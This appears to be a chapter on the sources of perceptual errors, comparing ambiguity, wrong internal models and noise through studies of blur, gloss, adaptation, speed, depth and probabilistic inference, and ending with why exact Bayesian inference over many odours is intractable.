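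An observer who assumes a reflectance of 0.5 would notice that something is wrong, because explaining the brightness would take a cosine of 1.04, and no cosine exceeds 1. An observer who treats the reflectance as unknown avoids both problems but learns much less about the slant. Any slant from 0° to 59° fits the brightness, with reflectances from 0.52 to 1, so this observer needs other evidence, such as the difference between the two eyes' images.

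### Blur that makes a city look like a toy

Photographers can make a real street look like a miniature by blurring the top and bottom of the picture, a trick known as tilt-shift miniaturization. It works because a lens focused on something close blurs everything nearer or farther away. If a lens with aperture diameter $A$ focuses at a distance $z_0$, a point $d$ times as far away produces a disc of blur with an angular diameter, in radians, of about

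$$b=\frac{A}{z_0}\left|1-\frac1d\right|$$

A typical human pupil is 4.6 millimetres wide. If the eye focuses at 6 centimetres, a point twice as far away has a blur of 2.2°. If it focuses at 785 metres, the blur is less than 0.0002°. Blur alone doesn't determine the focal distance $z_0$, because many combinations of $z_0$ and the relative distance $d$ produce the same blur. Perspective determines $d$ but not the scale, so blur and perspective together determine $z_0$.

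In 2010, Held, Cooper and colleagues, in *Using Blur to Affect Perceived Distance and Size*, tested whether people combine the cues in this way. To computer images of San Francisco, viewed from an average distance of 785 metres, they added the blur of an imaginary lens up to 60 metres wide. The widest lens produces the same blur at 785 metres as a human pupil does at 6 centimetres. The blur in almost everything people look at comes from a normal eye, and a viewer who wrongly assumes the same of these pictures should therefore see a tiny scene very close by.

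Viewers looked at each image with one eye for three seconds and estimated the distance from the camera to a marked building. They reported shorter distances when the blur was stronger. A simple blur gradient from top to bottom, which roughly matched the distances in the scene, had much the same effect as the accurate blur, while a gradient from left to right, which didn't match them, had much less effect.

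The experiment used data from only seven of its ten viewers, because two of the others had worked out distances by counting floors and one had assumed that blurrier meant farther away. Meese, Baker and Summers (2023), in *Blurring the boundary between models and reality*, regard this as a weakness of asking people for numerical estimates. They instead showed 108 students pairs of railway photographs, one of a real scene and one of a 1:76 scale model, and asked which was real. The photographs of models were always sharp, while those of real scenes had various kinds of blur.

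Without added blur, the students identified the real scene more often than chance. With blur at the top and bottom, they did significantly worse than chance, which means they tended to mistake the model for the real railway. Uniform blur and blur that increased towards the middle left them close to chance, so they weren't simply rejecting blurred pictures. A left-to-right gradient didn't bring their performance significantly below chance either.

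However, people may not do the full calculation. A sharp strip between two evenly blurred areas also pushed the students below chance, although it had almost no gradient of blur. The calculation also requires the size of the pupil, and Meese and colleagues know of no evidence that the visual system has access to it. The visual system could use an average pupil size, which would make the estimate less precise, or a cruder rule that takes this pattern of blur as a sign that something is near. Such a rule would fail on the same pictures, so the experiments show which assumption fails but not how the brain represents it.

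### Why bumps look glossy

A surface looks glossy when it reflects part of the light as a mirror would. The strength of these reflections is its specular reflectance. The highlights also depend on the lighting and the surface's shape, and people often judge a bumpy surface to be glossier than a flatter one of the same material. Earlier research found that gloss judgements follow the coverage, contrast and sharpness of the highlights. Deeper bumps can change these in the same direction as a shinier material would, so attributing the effect of the bumps to the material shifts the estimate of specular reflectance.

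Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, suggest that such errors arise because a developing visual system must learn without access to the true causes of its images. They rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces, either matte or glossy, and trained two kinds of neural network on them. One kind learned from correctly labelled images, while the other learned only to compress the images and predict their pixels, without labels. They then found the direction in the unlabelled networks' compressed code that best separated glossy surfaces from matte ones, and used it as a measure of gloss. Both kinds of network classified more than 99 per cent of new images correctly as glossy or matte.

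The networks differed on intermediate levels of gloss. Twenty people rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces from 1 to 6. The networks trained without labels accounted for 84 per cent of the variance in these ratings, compared with 73 per cent for the true specular reflectance and 40 per cent for the networks trained with labels.

Storrs and colleagues also made 20 sequences of seven images in which the bumps became deeper while the material stayed the same. People usually judged the bumpier surfaces to be glossier, but in seven sequences the apparent gloss was highest at an intermediate depth. The networks trained without labels predicted whether gloss would rise steadily or peak in the middle for 18 of the 20 sequences. The networks trained with labels mostly predicted the opposite of what people saw. The researchers had chosen sequences on which the two kinds of network disagreed, which helps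 distinguish between them but probably exaggerates how often they would differ on ordinary images.

These results show that a learner can acquire a good model of images and still mix up their causes the way people do. They don't show that people learn like these networks, or that a better observer could have avoided the mistakes.

### When the sensor changes

After watching dots drift in one direction for a while, people misjudge the direction of the next dots they see. If the new direction differs from the old one by less than about 90°, it seems to differ by more than it does. During this adaptation, the neurons that respond most to the old direction become less responsive.

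Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli (2009), in *Is the Homunculus “Aware” of Sensory Adaptation?*, asked whether later stages of processing in the brain take this change into account. They simulated 100 neurons with different preferred directions and two decoders, which are rules for estimating the direction from the neurons' responses. Both decoders pick the direction that makes the responses most probable. The "aware" decoder uses the neurons' current properties, while the "unaware" one uses their properties from before adaptation.

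The effect appears with just two neurons. Suppose one prefers 0° and the other 60°, and their responses fall off as Gaussians with a standard deviation of 40°. Dots moving at 30° make both respond equally. If adaptation to 0° reduces the first neuron's response by a fifth, the ratio of the first response to the second becomes 0.8. Before adaptation, dots moving at 36° would have produced this ratio, so an unaware decoder, which infers direction from the ratio without correcting for adaptation, estimates 36°. An aware decoder would multiply the first response by 1.25 and estimate 30°.

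In the full simulation, the aware decoder had no bias, while the unaware one shifted its estimates away from the old direction, as people do. Likewise, only the unaware decoder reproduced people's tendency to underestimate the contrast of patterns they see after a high-contrast one.

The agreement depends on what adaptation does to the neurons. If their preferred directions shift away from the old direction, the unaware decoder makes errors towards it instead. If all the neurons lose sensitivity by the same factor, the decoder makes no error, because the relative responses stay the same. Real neurons show a mixture of changes, and Seriès and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify a single source of the bias.

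Stocker and Simoncelli, in *Sensory Adaptation within a Bayesian Framework for Perception* (2005), proposed a rival explanation in which adaptation raises the signal-to-noise ratio of the measurements. This could bias perception even if later stages interpret those measurements correctly. *Attractive serial dependence overcomes repulsive neuronal adaptation* (2022) reports that when people judged the orientations of successive stimuli, activity in their visual cortex shifted away from the previous orientation but their answers shifted towards it. A decoder unaware of adaptation would have shifted the answers away as well, so it can't be the full explanation.

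### Cars and rotated digits

We can write down the correct model in all these examples, but not for cars. Beck and colleagues point out that recognising cars would be fairly simple if every image of a car came from one prototype plus noise. Real cars vary in shape, size and configuration, and most people have never seen most of them, so every observer's model has gaps like the missing convertible.

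Handwritten digits are simpler, but still too complicated for an exact model to be practical. Beck and colleagues treat each image as a point in a space that has one dimension for every pixel. As a 2 rotates, its point traces a curve, and a rotating 3 traces another. These curves bend and tangle, so a common approximation replaces each with a straight line that touches it at a familiar example, then assigns a new image to the digit whose line is nearest.

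In a toy example with two-pixel images, a 2 rotated by an angle $t$ produces the point $(\cos t,\sin t)$ and a 3 produces $(\cos t-0.7,\ \sin t)$. An approximate model replaces each curve with its tangent line at $t=0$, and an image is classified by the nearer line. Both lines are vertical, with first coordinates of 1 for the 2s and 0.3 for the 3s. A 2 rotated by 20° has a first coordinate of 0.94, so it is classified correctly. A 2 rotated by 60° has a first coordinate of 0.5, so it is classified as a 3. The exact curves would give the right answer, because the point lies on the curve for the 2s and is 0.48 away from the curve for the 3s.

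The approximation misclassifies every 2 rotated by between about 49° and 90°, although the images contain no noise. Removing noise from the eye or the brain would not prevent these mistakes. Adding familiar examples, each with its own line, would prevent many of them but require more memory and more comparisons.

### Illusions from a correct model

An observer with a perfect model of image formation still makes errors, because images are ambiguous. In 2002, Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson argued that many motion illusions are errors of this kind. Their model observer expects slow movement to be more common than fast. According to Beck and colleagues, the model accounts for a wide variety of motion percepts with one adjustable number, the ratio $r$ of the width of the likelihood to the standard deviation of the prior.

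In a simple Gaussian version, the prior is centred on a speed of zero and the posterior mean for a measured speed $m$ is

$$\hat v=\frac{m}{1+r^2}$$

A clear pattern with $r=0.5$ and a measured speed of 10 degrees per second seems to move at 8. A faint one with $r=1$ and the same measured speed seems to move at 5. Both estimates are too low if the patterns really move at 10, but no other estimation rule has a smaller average squared error if slow movement is as common as the prior implies.

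Kim and Burge (2018), in *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes*, found a similar pattern in a task with known correct answers. Tilt is the direction in which a surface leans. The ground has a tilt of 90°, and the sides of tree trunks have tilts of 0° or 180°. People looked at small patches of natural scenes through a virtual opening and set a marker to the tilt at the centre. When the true tilt was 60°, their most common wrong answers were 0° and 90°. They made no such systematic errors with artificial flat surfaces of the same tilt, slant, distance and contrast.

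Kim and Burge used 600 million measurements from natural scenes, for which they had exact distances, to find how accurately tilt can be estimated from three image cues (the gradients of brightness, texture and the difference between the eyes' views). For each combination of cue values, they calculated the average true tilt, which is the estimate with the smallest squared error for someone who has only those cues. The errors in these estimates closely matched people's errors and tended to occur on the same patches, even though the researchers had not fitted any parameters to human answers.

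The mix of tilts shown in the experiment added to the errors. Every tilt appeared equally often, but 0° and 90° are far more common in natural scenes. People's expectations suit natural scenes, so they were wrong for the experiment.

### Telling the two kinds of error apart

An observer with a correct model can err away from common stimulus values as well as towards them, so the direction of an error doesn't reveal its source. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (Jeon, Choi and Kwon, 2025) describes how this happens. If the senses represent common stimuli more finely than rare ones, noise inside the observer can push its estimates away from the common values, while noise in the stimulus pulls them towards those values. The errors after adaptation therefore don't by themselves prove that the decoder is unaware of the adaptation.

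A better test is to sort the trials by the observer's answer instead of by the truth. If an observer with a correct model reports the posterior mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid\hat s]=\hat s$$

All the images that lead to the same answer have that answer as their posterior mean, so the true values behind them must average to it. The answers of the observer who assumes the wrong reflectance don't match this average. If every surface has a reflectance of 0.6, those that seem slanted by 49.5° are all slanted by 30°. Kim and Burge's observers did much better. When they answered 60°, the most likely true tilt was 60°, even though they often gave other answers when the true tilt was 60°. Their answers predicted the true tilt about as well in natural scenes as with the artificial surfaces.

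Another test is to give the observer more evidence of the same kind, which shrinks errors from ambiguity because the prior matters less. With $r=0.1$, for example, the pattern with a measured speed of 10 seems to move at 9.9. But the observer with the wrong reflectance stays at 49.5° however many pixels there are. The evidence must be of the same kind because a new cue can also reduce an error from a wrong model. In the bias formula, a cue without the error adds to the denominator but not the numerator.

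Researchers can also compare people with the best possible performance on the same images. For tilt, the best estimate from the three cues makes much the same errors as people do, so ambiguity is a good explanation for those errors. Errors about gloss seem different. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026), 295 people matched the gloss of objects in 3,888 rendered images, which combined 36 shapes with 36 kinds of lighting and three viewpoints for each pair. Their average settings had a correlation of only 0.52 with the true reflectance. Yet people agreed closely with each other, with a typical correlation of 0.86 between one person's settings and the average of the others'.

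A deep neural network trained on many additional images and their true reflectances reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the truth, so the images contained much more information about reflectance than people extracted. A network with a single filter, which responds to small bright spots and diagonal streaks, correlated at 0.65 with people's judgements, while the accurate deep network stayed below 0.5. Morimoto and colleagues conclude that people judge gloss by relatively simple computations and don't try to recover the physical reflectance.

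This is good evidence that ambiguity alone doesn't explain the errors. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the deep network had learned the statistics of these artificial scenes, while people brought expectations from ordinary life. Some of their errors may come from a model that works well for real objects, just as expectations about natural scenes caused errors when every tilt was equally common. Repeating the comparison with photographs of real objects with measured reflectance would show how much of the gap remains.

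## Do people misperceive because of noise or because of wrong models?

People often give different answers when they see the same picture twice. In most models of perception, this comes from internal noise, the random variation in receptors, neurons and attention. Beck and colleagues argued in 2012 that in complex tasks most of the variation in answers comes instead from suboptimal inference, such as giving equal weight to two polls that aren't equally reliable. Later experiments support them only in part. Much of the loss of accuracy arises while people combine evidence, but a large share of that loss is random, and a fixed wrong model doesn't produce random errors on its own.

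### How a wrong model can look like noise

In the usual model, a group of noisy neurons sends signals to a decision unit, and removing the noise would make performance perfect. Beck and colleagues simulated a case in which the calculation matters far more than the noise. Two detectors had to tell whether a striped patch was tilted by +5° or −5°, with a little random noise on every pixel. Each detector multiplied the pixels by a list of weights, called a filter, and added up the results. One filter was the best possible for these stripes, and the other was the best for stripes half as wide.

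They scaled both filters so that the average response to a +5° patch was 1. The responses of the mistuned detector then had 54 times the standard deviation of the other's. The reason is geometrical. If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the scaled response has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{|d|\cos\varphi}$$

where $d$ is half the difference between the two tilted images and $\varphi$ is the angle between $d$ and the filter, when both are treated as lists of numbers. The best filter points in the same direction as $d$, so its cosine is 1. A ratio of 54 means that the mistuned filter has a cosine of 1/54. It picks up almost none of the difference between the images but lets through just as much noise.

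If the best filter's response had a standard deviation of 0.01, its detector would practically never confuse the two tilts. The mistuned detector's response would have a standard deviation of 0.54, and it would get about 3 per cent of patches wrong.

Beck and colleagues attribute more than 98 per cent of the mistuned detector's variability to its filter, measured by standard deviation. As a share of the variance, it would be 99.97 per cent. How the variability is divided between the filter and the pixel noise is partly arbitrary, because their effects multiply. Without the noise, the mistuned detector would give the same response every time, and with the right filter it would vary very little, so removing either the noise or the wrong filter would remove nearly all the errors.

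Their second simulation used a network that combined sight and sound to locate an object. Its output neurons fired at random, independently of each other, and this randomness averaged out as the network grew. A large network with the right connections came close to the best precision its inputs allowed, but a network whose connections gave too much weight to the less reliable sense stayed well short of that limit however many neurons it had.

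In the hunter example, the right weights for eye and ear give an error variance of 3.2, and the plain average gives 5. Suppose that $n$ output neurons add a variance of $100/n$. The totals are then 4.2 and 6 with 100 neurons, and 3.21 and 5.01 with 10,000. The extra neurons remove almost all the output noise, but the wrong weights still add 1.8 to the variance.

This argument applies only to noise that is independent across neurons. If all the neurons shared a fluctuation with a variance of 2, adding more neurons would never bring the total below 5.2. The simulations therefore show that a wrong calculation can matter more than noise, but they don't show how often it does in a real brain.

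Beck and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. When monkeys follow a moving target with their eyes, errors in the sensory estimates of speed, direction and timing explain 92 per cent of the variation in their eye movements. If the errors came from noise, it would be odd for the brain's sensory processing to be so much noisier than its motor control. Beck and colleagues suggest that sensory processing has the harder inference problem, since its neurons probably suit natural images better than moving dots, while an eyeball is simple to control. They expect people to be close to optimal at simple tasks, such as detecting a few photons in a dark room, and far from it at recognising objects.

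They also point to image-recognition software, which in 2012 was far worse than people even though cameras had better optics than the eye. Their point about cameras has held up well, because software has since caught up mainly through better learning methods and more data, and hardly at all through less noisy cameras.

### What repeated trials can and can't reveal

In a double-pass experiment, people judge a long series of stimuli and later judge exactly the same series again. Internal noise differs between the two passes, while anything the stimulus causes stays the same. Suppose someone has to say which of two surfaces is farther away, and decides by the sign of an internal estimate $D$ of the difference. On the two passes, this estimate is

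$$D_1=V+W_1,\qquad D_2=V+W_2$$

where $V$ depends on the stimuli and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are independent samples of noise. If $V$ varies from trial to trial with variance $\sigma_E^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_I^2$, the correlation between the passes is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_I^2}$$

Experimenters can't observe $D$, but they can count how often the two answers agree. When the surfaces are equally far away and the observer has no preference for either answer, the chance of agreement is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. Pure noise gives 50 per cent agreement. Equal shares of noise and stimulus effects give a correlation of $\rho=0.5$ and agreement on two thirds of trials. Experimenters can work out the total variance from the smallest difference the observer can reliably detect, then use the rate of agreement to divide it between noise and stimulus effects.

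The repeatable part of the error does not have to come from a wrong model, because ambiguous images cause repeatable errors even in an observer with a correct model. If scenes with speeds of 8 and 12 produce the same image equally often, the best estimate under squared error is 10, which is wrong by 2 every time.

Inconsistent errors can also come from a wrong model. The mistuned detector gives different responses to the same patch because its filter amplifies noise that changes from one presentation to the next. In a double-pass experiment, nearly all of its errors would look like internal noise, although a better filter would remove those errors.

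Researchers can resolve the first ambiguity with an image-computable ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible estimate from an image's pixels. Suppose the total variance of a person's errors is 4, and half of it is repeatable. If the ideal observer's errors on the same images also have a variance of 2, the person's repeatable errors are no larger than the unavoidable ones. If the ideal observer's variance is 0.5, the remaining 1.5 of the person's repeatable variance comes from a worse calculation. This comparison doesn't show how much of the random half is amplified noise.

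### Speed and depth in natural scenes

Burge and Geisler (2015), in *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, built an ideal observer for estimating speed. They moved patches of natural photographs behind a small opening at known speeds, for about a quarter of a second each. Their program applies the blur of the eye's optics and the limits of its receptors, then uses eight filters chosen because they carry the most information about speed. A single filter is of little use because its response also depends on the pattern in the photograph. The program therefore uses how the eight responses vary together, and picks the speed that makes those responses most probable.

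Burge, Geisler and a third person judged which of two movies was faster. Each saw 7,000 movies and never saw the same one twice. Their sensitivity was between 0.50 and 0.64 times the ideal observer's, but it rose and fell with the ideal observer's across all the speeds. Scaling the ideal observer's sensitivity down by one number for each person accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in that person's sensitivity. With simple drifting stripes, which vary less than photographs, the ideal observer could detect speed differences about 30 per cent smaller. People improved by almost exactly the same amount, which Burge and Geisler predicted without adjusting any parameter.

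This suggests that the visual system handles the variety of natural images almost as well as it could, and that the remaining loss in performance comes from something that affects every condition alike, as internal noise would. But Burge and Geisler acknowledge that their single number could also reflect some other inefficiency. A slightly mistuned filter, for example, might lower sensitivity by a similar factor in every condition.

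People's answers on individual trials are more compatible with a wrong calculation than their overall scores are. When both movies had the same speed, the scaled-down ideal observer's answers matched its own earlier answers about 58 per cent of the time, while people's answers matched the observer's only about 53 per cent of the time. The agreement formula converts these figures to correlations of roughly 0.25 and 0.09. People's overall scores matched the ideal observer's very well, but their errors on particular movies matched its errors much less closely.

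Chin and Burge (2020) again compared people with an ideal observer for speed. According to the summary in White and Burge (2025), *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, some people were less efficient than others almost entirely because they had more internal noise. The part of their variance that came from the stimuli was much the same for everyone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong models are the main reason people differ. A mistake that everyone shares would not show up in those differences, so learning about the calculation itself depends on the comparison with the ideal observer.

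White and Burge used the double-pass method to study depth perception. Three people, again including White and Burge, saw pairs of small patches from stereo photographs of real scenes and judged which patch was farther away. A laser had measured the distance at every pixel. Each person judged 10,000 different pairs twice. In half of these pairs, both eyes saw the same image of each patch, which removed the surfaces' bumps and slopes but kept their patterns.

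With the natural patches, the correlation between passes was about 0.5, so the stimuli and internal noise limited performance about equally. Surfaces with more variation in depth were harder to judge, but people also judged them more consistently across passes. Most of the added difficulty therefore came from errors that the stimulus caused in the same way each time. Flattening the patches removed this effect.

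Different people also made similar errors on the same patches. After White and Burge removed the effect of noise, the correlation between two people's estimates averaged 0.79 for natural patches with a lot of depth variation and 0.59 for those with little. As with speed, people differed mainly in their internal noise, which accounted for 81 per cent of the variance between observers in the experiment with natural depth.

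Internal noise made up half the variance in these results, which counts against the claim that it is a minor factor. The other half consists of errors that all three people shared. These could come from ambiguity in the images or from a wrong model that the three had in common, and it is unclear which, because White and Burge did not run an ideal observer on these patches. They did test some simple candidates for such a model, such as averaging the depth over a fixed area or using the nearest point, but each explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in answers.

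The noise figure also includes everything that differed between the passes, such as lapses of attention, small eye movements and the influence of the previous trial. Because the researchers gave all patches the same average brightness and contrast, the stimuli probably matter more in ordinary life than they did in this experiment.

### Imprecise inference

The experiments on speed and depth can't distinguish noise that enters through the senses from noise that arises during the calculation. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task to separate the two. On each trial, people saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, about three per second, which the researchers described as cards drawn from one of two decks. The cards in each deck tended to tilt in a different direction, but the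 tilts overlapped a lot. People then had to name the deck. The best strategy is to calculate how strongly each card favours one deck over the other, as a log-likelihood ratio, and add up the results.

Noise in this task can arise when people see the cards, weigh them, or make the final choice. Noise in the final choice enters only once, so it doesn't grow with the number of cards. Noise in seeing or weighing the cards enters with every card, so it accumulates. People's choices became more variable as the number of cards rose, which rules out the final choice as the main source of noise.

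To test people's eyesight, the researchers sometimes asked only about the tilt of the last card. People could distinguish tilts to within about 2.4°. Poor eyesight alone could explain their choices about decks only if this figure were about 21°. In a model with all three sources of variability, inference accounted for 89 per cent of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96 per cent in the second.

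So far this supports Beck and colleagues. But the researchers also repeated every sequence of cards later in the session without telling the participants. Someone who consistently applies a wrong rule should make the same choice both times, and people often didn't. Consistent biases accounted for only 33 per cent of the total loss with two decks and 37 per cent with three. Most of the rest came from random fluctuations in the inference itself, which wasted 29 per cent of the information in each card in the two-deck task.

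People showed two familiar biases, giving too much weight to the most recent cards and to cards close to vertical or horizontal. Together these biases explained 72 per cent of the consistent part with two decks and 46 per cent with three.

If people kept changing their rule, their choices would look random in this analysis. But if they had changed it slowly during the session, they should have chosen more consistently when two showings of a sequence were close together than when they were far apart. Drugowitsch and colleagues found no significant difference. Amplified noise is harder to rule out, because a poor method of weighing the cards could enlarge small errors in seeing them. But those errors were only 2.4°, and the biases the researchers found don't look severe enough to enlarge them nearly tenfold.

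Inference was the main source of error in this task, as Beck and colleagues say. But they attribute this error to deterministic approximations, and about two thirds of the loss wasn't deterministic.

### When the probabilities are in plain view

People often have a wrong model because they learned it poorly, so one way to study how they calculate with a model is to show it to them. The 24 subjects of *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* saw a row of a hundred dots and were asked to think of them as children in a courtyard seen from above. One child, chosen at random, had thrown a ball towards the opposite wall, and throws were less accurate the farther the ball went. The subjects saw where the ball landed and had to say which child threw it. The dots showed the prior directly, and their arrangement changed on every trial.

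After training with bell-shaped arrangements, a third of the subjects continued with them, a third got single-peaked arrangements of various shapes, and the rest got arrangements that mostly had two peaks. The researchers scored each answer by dividing its chance of success by that of the best possible answer. All three groups fell short of the best score, but subjects did no worse with two peaks than with one. In earlier experiments, where people had to learn the prior from experience, they had a lot of trouble with two peaks. That trouble seems to have come from learning the prior rather than from calculating with it.

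To find out why even these subjects fell short, the researchers compared 24 models of the observer, made by combining three ways of deciding with the presence or absence of three further flaws. The decision rule that fitted best was random. It chooses a location $s$ with a probability proportional to a power of its posterior probability:

$$P(\text{choose } s)\propto p(s\mid x)^{\kappa}$$

If two locations have posterior probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, an observer with $\kappa=1$ picks the more probable one 70 per cent of the time. This is called probability matching, and the data ruled it out. With $\kappa=2$ the figure is 84 per cent, and with $\kappa=5$ almost 99. The researchers showed that random noise in the posterior produces choices that follow this formula closely. Deciding from a limited number of random samples drawn from the posterior does too. The fit therefore shows that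 something random happens between the posterior and the choice, but it doesn't identify the source of the randomness.

### Searching for a tilted ellipse

The same problem arose in a visual search study, *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*. Its 30 participants looked at four ellipses and said whether one was a target. Targets tended to lean clockwise and the others anticlockwise. The tilt was easier to see in long, thin ellipses than in rounder ones. The best rule is to convert each tilt into odds that the ellipse is a target, with odds closer to 1 for rounder ellipses, and to answer "present" if the average of the four odds is above 1.

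The researchers had measured each person's sensory noise in a separate task with single ellipses, and they used these measurements to restrict the noise levels in their models. This let them compare people with an optimal observer that had the same sensory noise. On average, people's sensitivity was 18.1 per cent lower than the optimal observer's.

How much flaws in the calculation mattered compared with sensory noise depended on the viewing time. With unlimited time, these flaws caused about 93 per cent of the total loss and sensory noise caused the remaining 7. When the ellipses appeared for only 67 milliseconds, their share dropped to 27 per cent because there was much more sensory noise. The loss from the calculation itself was about the same in both conditions. Whether noise or inference dominates therefore depends partly on how hard the experimenter made the ellipses to see.

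The researchers then tried to find out what was wrong with the calculation by simulating an optimal observer with each of four flaws. One was pure noise, added at random to the odds. Two were wrong models, which exaggerated either how much the tilts vary or how much sensory noise there is. The last was a mixture, a belief about sensory noise that fluctuates from item to item. All four changed the observer's evidence in nearly the same way, by adding a roughly Gaussian error. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from the yes-or-no answers which flaw people had, so the 18.1 per cent measures imperfect inference in general and not wrong models specifically.

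### A wrong model of one's own noise

Noise and wrong models can also occur together, when people misjudge how noisy they are. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, report six experiments with 128 participants in total. People saw eight striped patches for 150 milliseconds and judged whether their average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of horizontal. The researchers made the task harder either by lowering the contrast, so that each patch was difficult to see, or by making the tilts more varied, so that the average was difficult to work out. They chose the levels so that each change lowered accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points.

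On some trials, people first saw a letter on the screen indicating that one answer had a 75 per cent chance of being correct. Someone who can't judge the tilt well should rely more on this hint. People did so when the contrast was low. When the tilts were varied, they relied on the hint even less than in the easy condition, although they made more mistakes.

People were also overconfident about the varied patches. In one experiment they rated their confidence. In another they could skip the judgement and take a 75 per cent chance of a reward instead. They skipped low-contrast trials more often than high-variability ones, even though they were equally accurate on both.

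Herce Castañón and colleagues call this noise blindness. They argue that combining varied tilts adds noise inside the observer, which the observer's own model leaves out. A model of such an observer fitted people's choices clearly better than a model of an observer who knows about all the noise. It also fitted better than a model of one who knows about the noise but can't tell which trials have varied tilts. People could identify the varied trials about 76 per cent of the time, and they used the hint too little even on the trials they identified correctly. They didn't learn from experience, although they found out after every choice whether it was right.

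Displays of four patches were no easier than displays of eight, though they should have been if people were looking at only a few of the patches. That was another possible explanation, since skipping patches matters more when the patches differ.

As in the earlier example with two categories, this false belief does no harm when both answers are equally likely beforehand. It leads to worse decisions only when people have to weigh the evidence against a hint, a bet or the option to pass. An experiment without such choices would have revealed the noise but not the wrong model.

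### Does task complexity explain the disagreement?

Beck and colleagues predict that suboptimal inference matters more as tasks get more complex. That could reconcile the results if judging speed and depth is simple and combining many cards or tilts is complex. But the experiments that varied the difficulty of the inference give little support to the prediction. In the search task, making the tilts of targets and non-targets overlap more had no detectable effect on the shortfall. In the courtyard task, two-peaked priors did no more harm than bell-shaped ones. Going from two decks to three increased the total loss, but the share due to consistent biases barely changed.

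Judging speed optimally takes a much harder calculation than adding up the evidence from a few cards. The ideal observer needs eight filters and has to know how their responses vary together at every speed. Practice may be a better explanation than complexity. People judge speed and depth all day, and evolution has had a long time to shape how they do it, whereas nobody had seen the decks of cards before the experiment. None of these experiments varied practice and complexity separately, so this remains a guess.

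All of them are also far simpler than the tasks Beck and colleagues had most in mind, such as recognising a car. This is partly unavoidable, because measuring a shortfall requires knowing the best possible performance, and nobody can write down an ideal observer for cars. The thesis is therefore hardest to test on complex tasks, where it is also most plausible.

A trained neural network can partly test whether people are optimal, since they can't be if the network extracts much more information from the same images. One network did so in the gloss experiments of Morimoto and colleagues. Hundreds of people also shared errors in those experiments, which noise can't explain. The evidence therefore favours a wrong or simplified model in the case of gloss, although the network had the advantage of training on such images.

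### Can flexible observer models be refuted?

Critics complain that Bayesian models have so many adjustable parameters that they can fit almost anyone's behaviour. The search experiment shows how this happens. When the researchers removed the limits on sensory noise and on lapses (trials where people guess at random), the estimated shortfall fell from 18.1 to 11.7 per cent. The average lapse rate rose from about 4 to 14 per cent, and for some people it exceeded 50 per cent. It is hard to believe that those people guessed on half the trials. Errors that came from bad inference had been counted as lapses, so a researcher who fitted only this version would have thought people closer to optimal than they were.

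Even so, the data ruled out some models. The perfect Bayesian observer failed with or without the limits. So did several simple rules, such as answering from the average tilt or the spread of the tilts. Another rule, answering "present" if the most clockwise ellipse leans far enough, fitted as well as the imperfect Bayesian model when all the ellipses were equally easy to see, and more data from that experiment couldn't have separated the two. The rule failed once the display mixed easy and hard ellipses, because it has no natural way to give the hard ones less weight.

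The researchers also checked whether their preferred model won only because it was flexible. They generated artificial data from each of their 14 models and fitted all the models to every data set. The imperfect Bayesian model was never the best fit to data from another model, so the finding that people take reliability into account is not an artifact of that flexibility. But the model includes an error term of adjustable size and unspecified origin, which would be very hard to refute because the term would just be larger if people did worse.

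Predictions are much easier to prove wrong when the model has nothing left to adjust. Burge and Geisler fixed their model's one parameter with natural movies and then predicted the results for drifting stripes, a prediction that could easily have failed. In the card task, a direct measurement of people's eyesight ruled out an explanation that had an adjustable noise level and would otherwise have fitted the data tolerably well.

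Beck and colleagues propose a test of this kind for their own thesis. Models of motion perception include a number for how uncertain the observer's measurement of speed is, which researchers usually take to reflect internal noise. If so, the number should be the same for moving dots and moving stripes that carry equal information about speed. Beck and colleagues expect it to be much larger for dots, because they assume that the brain's motion filters suit stripes better. Equal numbers would be evidence against their thesis. A larger number for dots would show that the calculation matters, although part of the difference could still come from noise that poorly suited filters amplify.

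## Why can a finite computer not carry out exact Bayesian inference in general?

Even an observer with a correct model and no internal noise would need time to calculate. Exact Bayesian inference generally requires summing over every combination of hidden causes that could have produced the data, and each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of combinations. Many models allow a shortcut, but computer scientists have good reason to think that no shortcut works for all models. Their proofs rest on unproved assumptions.

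### Which odours are in the air?

The earlier example of smell shows how quickly this sum grows. Grabska-Barwińska, Beck and colleagues, in *Demixing odors*, assume that receptors of type $i$ fire at random, with an average count of

$$r_0+\sum_j w_{ij}c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the concentration of odour $j$, $w_{ij}$ is how strongly that odour drives the receptor, and $r_0$ is background activity. Each odour is present with a small probability, independently of the others.

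Suppose an animal wants to know whether there is coffee in the air. Let $r$ be the activity of all the receptors, and let $s_j$ be 1 if odour $j$ is present and 0 if it isn't. If coffee is odour 1 and there are $m$ possible odours, the answer is

$$P(s_1=1\mid r)=\sum_{s_2,\dots,s_m}P(s_1=1,s_2,\dots,s_m\mid r)$$

Working this out term by term requires checking all $2^m$ combinations of odours. There are about a billion combinations for 30 odours and about $10^{30}$ for 100. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about one second for 30 odours and about 40 trillion years for 100. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more odours in the same time.

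The animal can't consider one odour at a time, because different odours can explain the same receptor activity. Suppose one receptor fires whenever coffee or toast is present, and each has a prior probability of 10 per cent. If the receptor fires, the probability of coffee rises to 53 per cent. If a second receptor that responds only to toast also fires, the probability of coffee falls back to 10 per cent. The probability of coffee therefore depends on whether toast is present, which in turn depends on every odour that shares a receptor with toast. If each odour had its own receptor, the animal could assess 100 odours separately.

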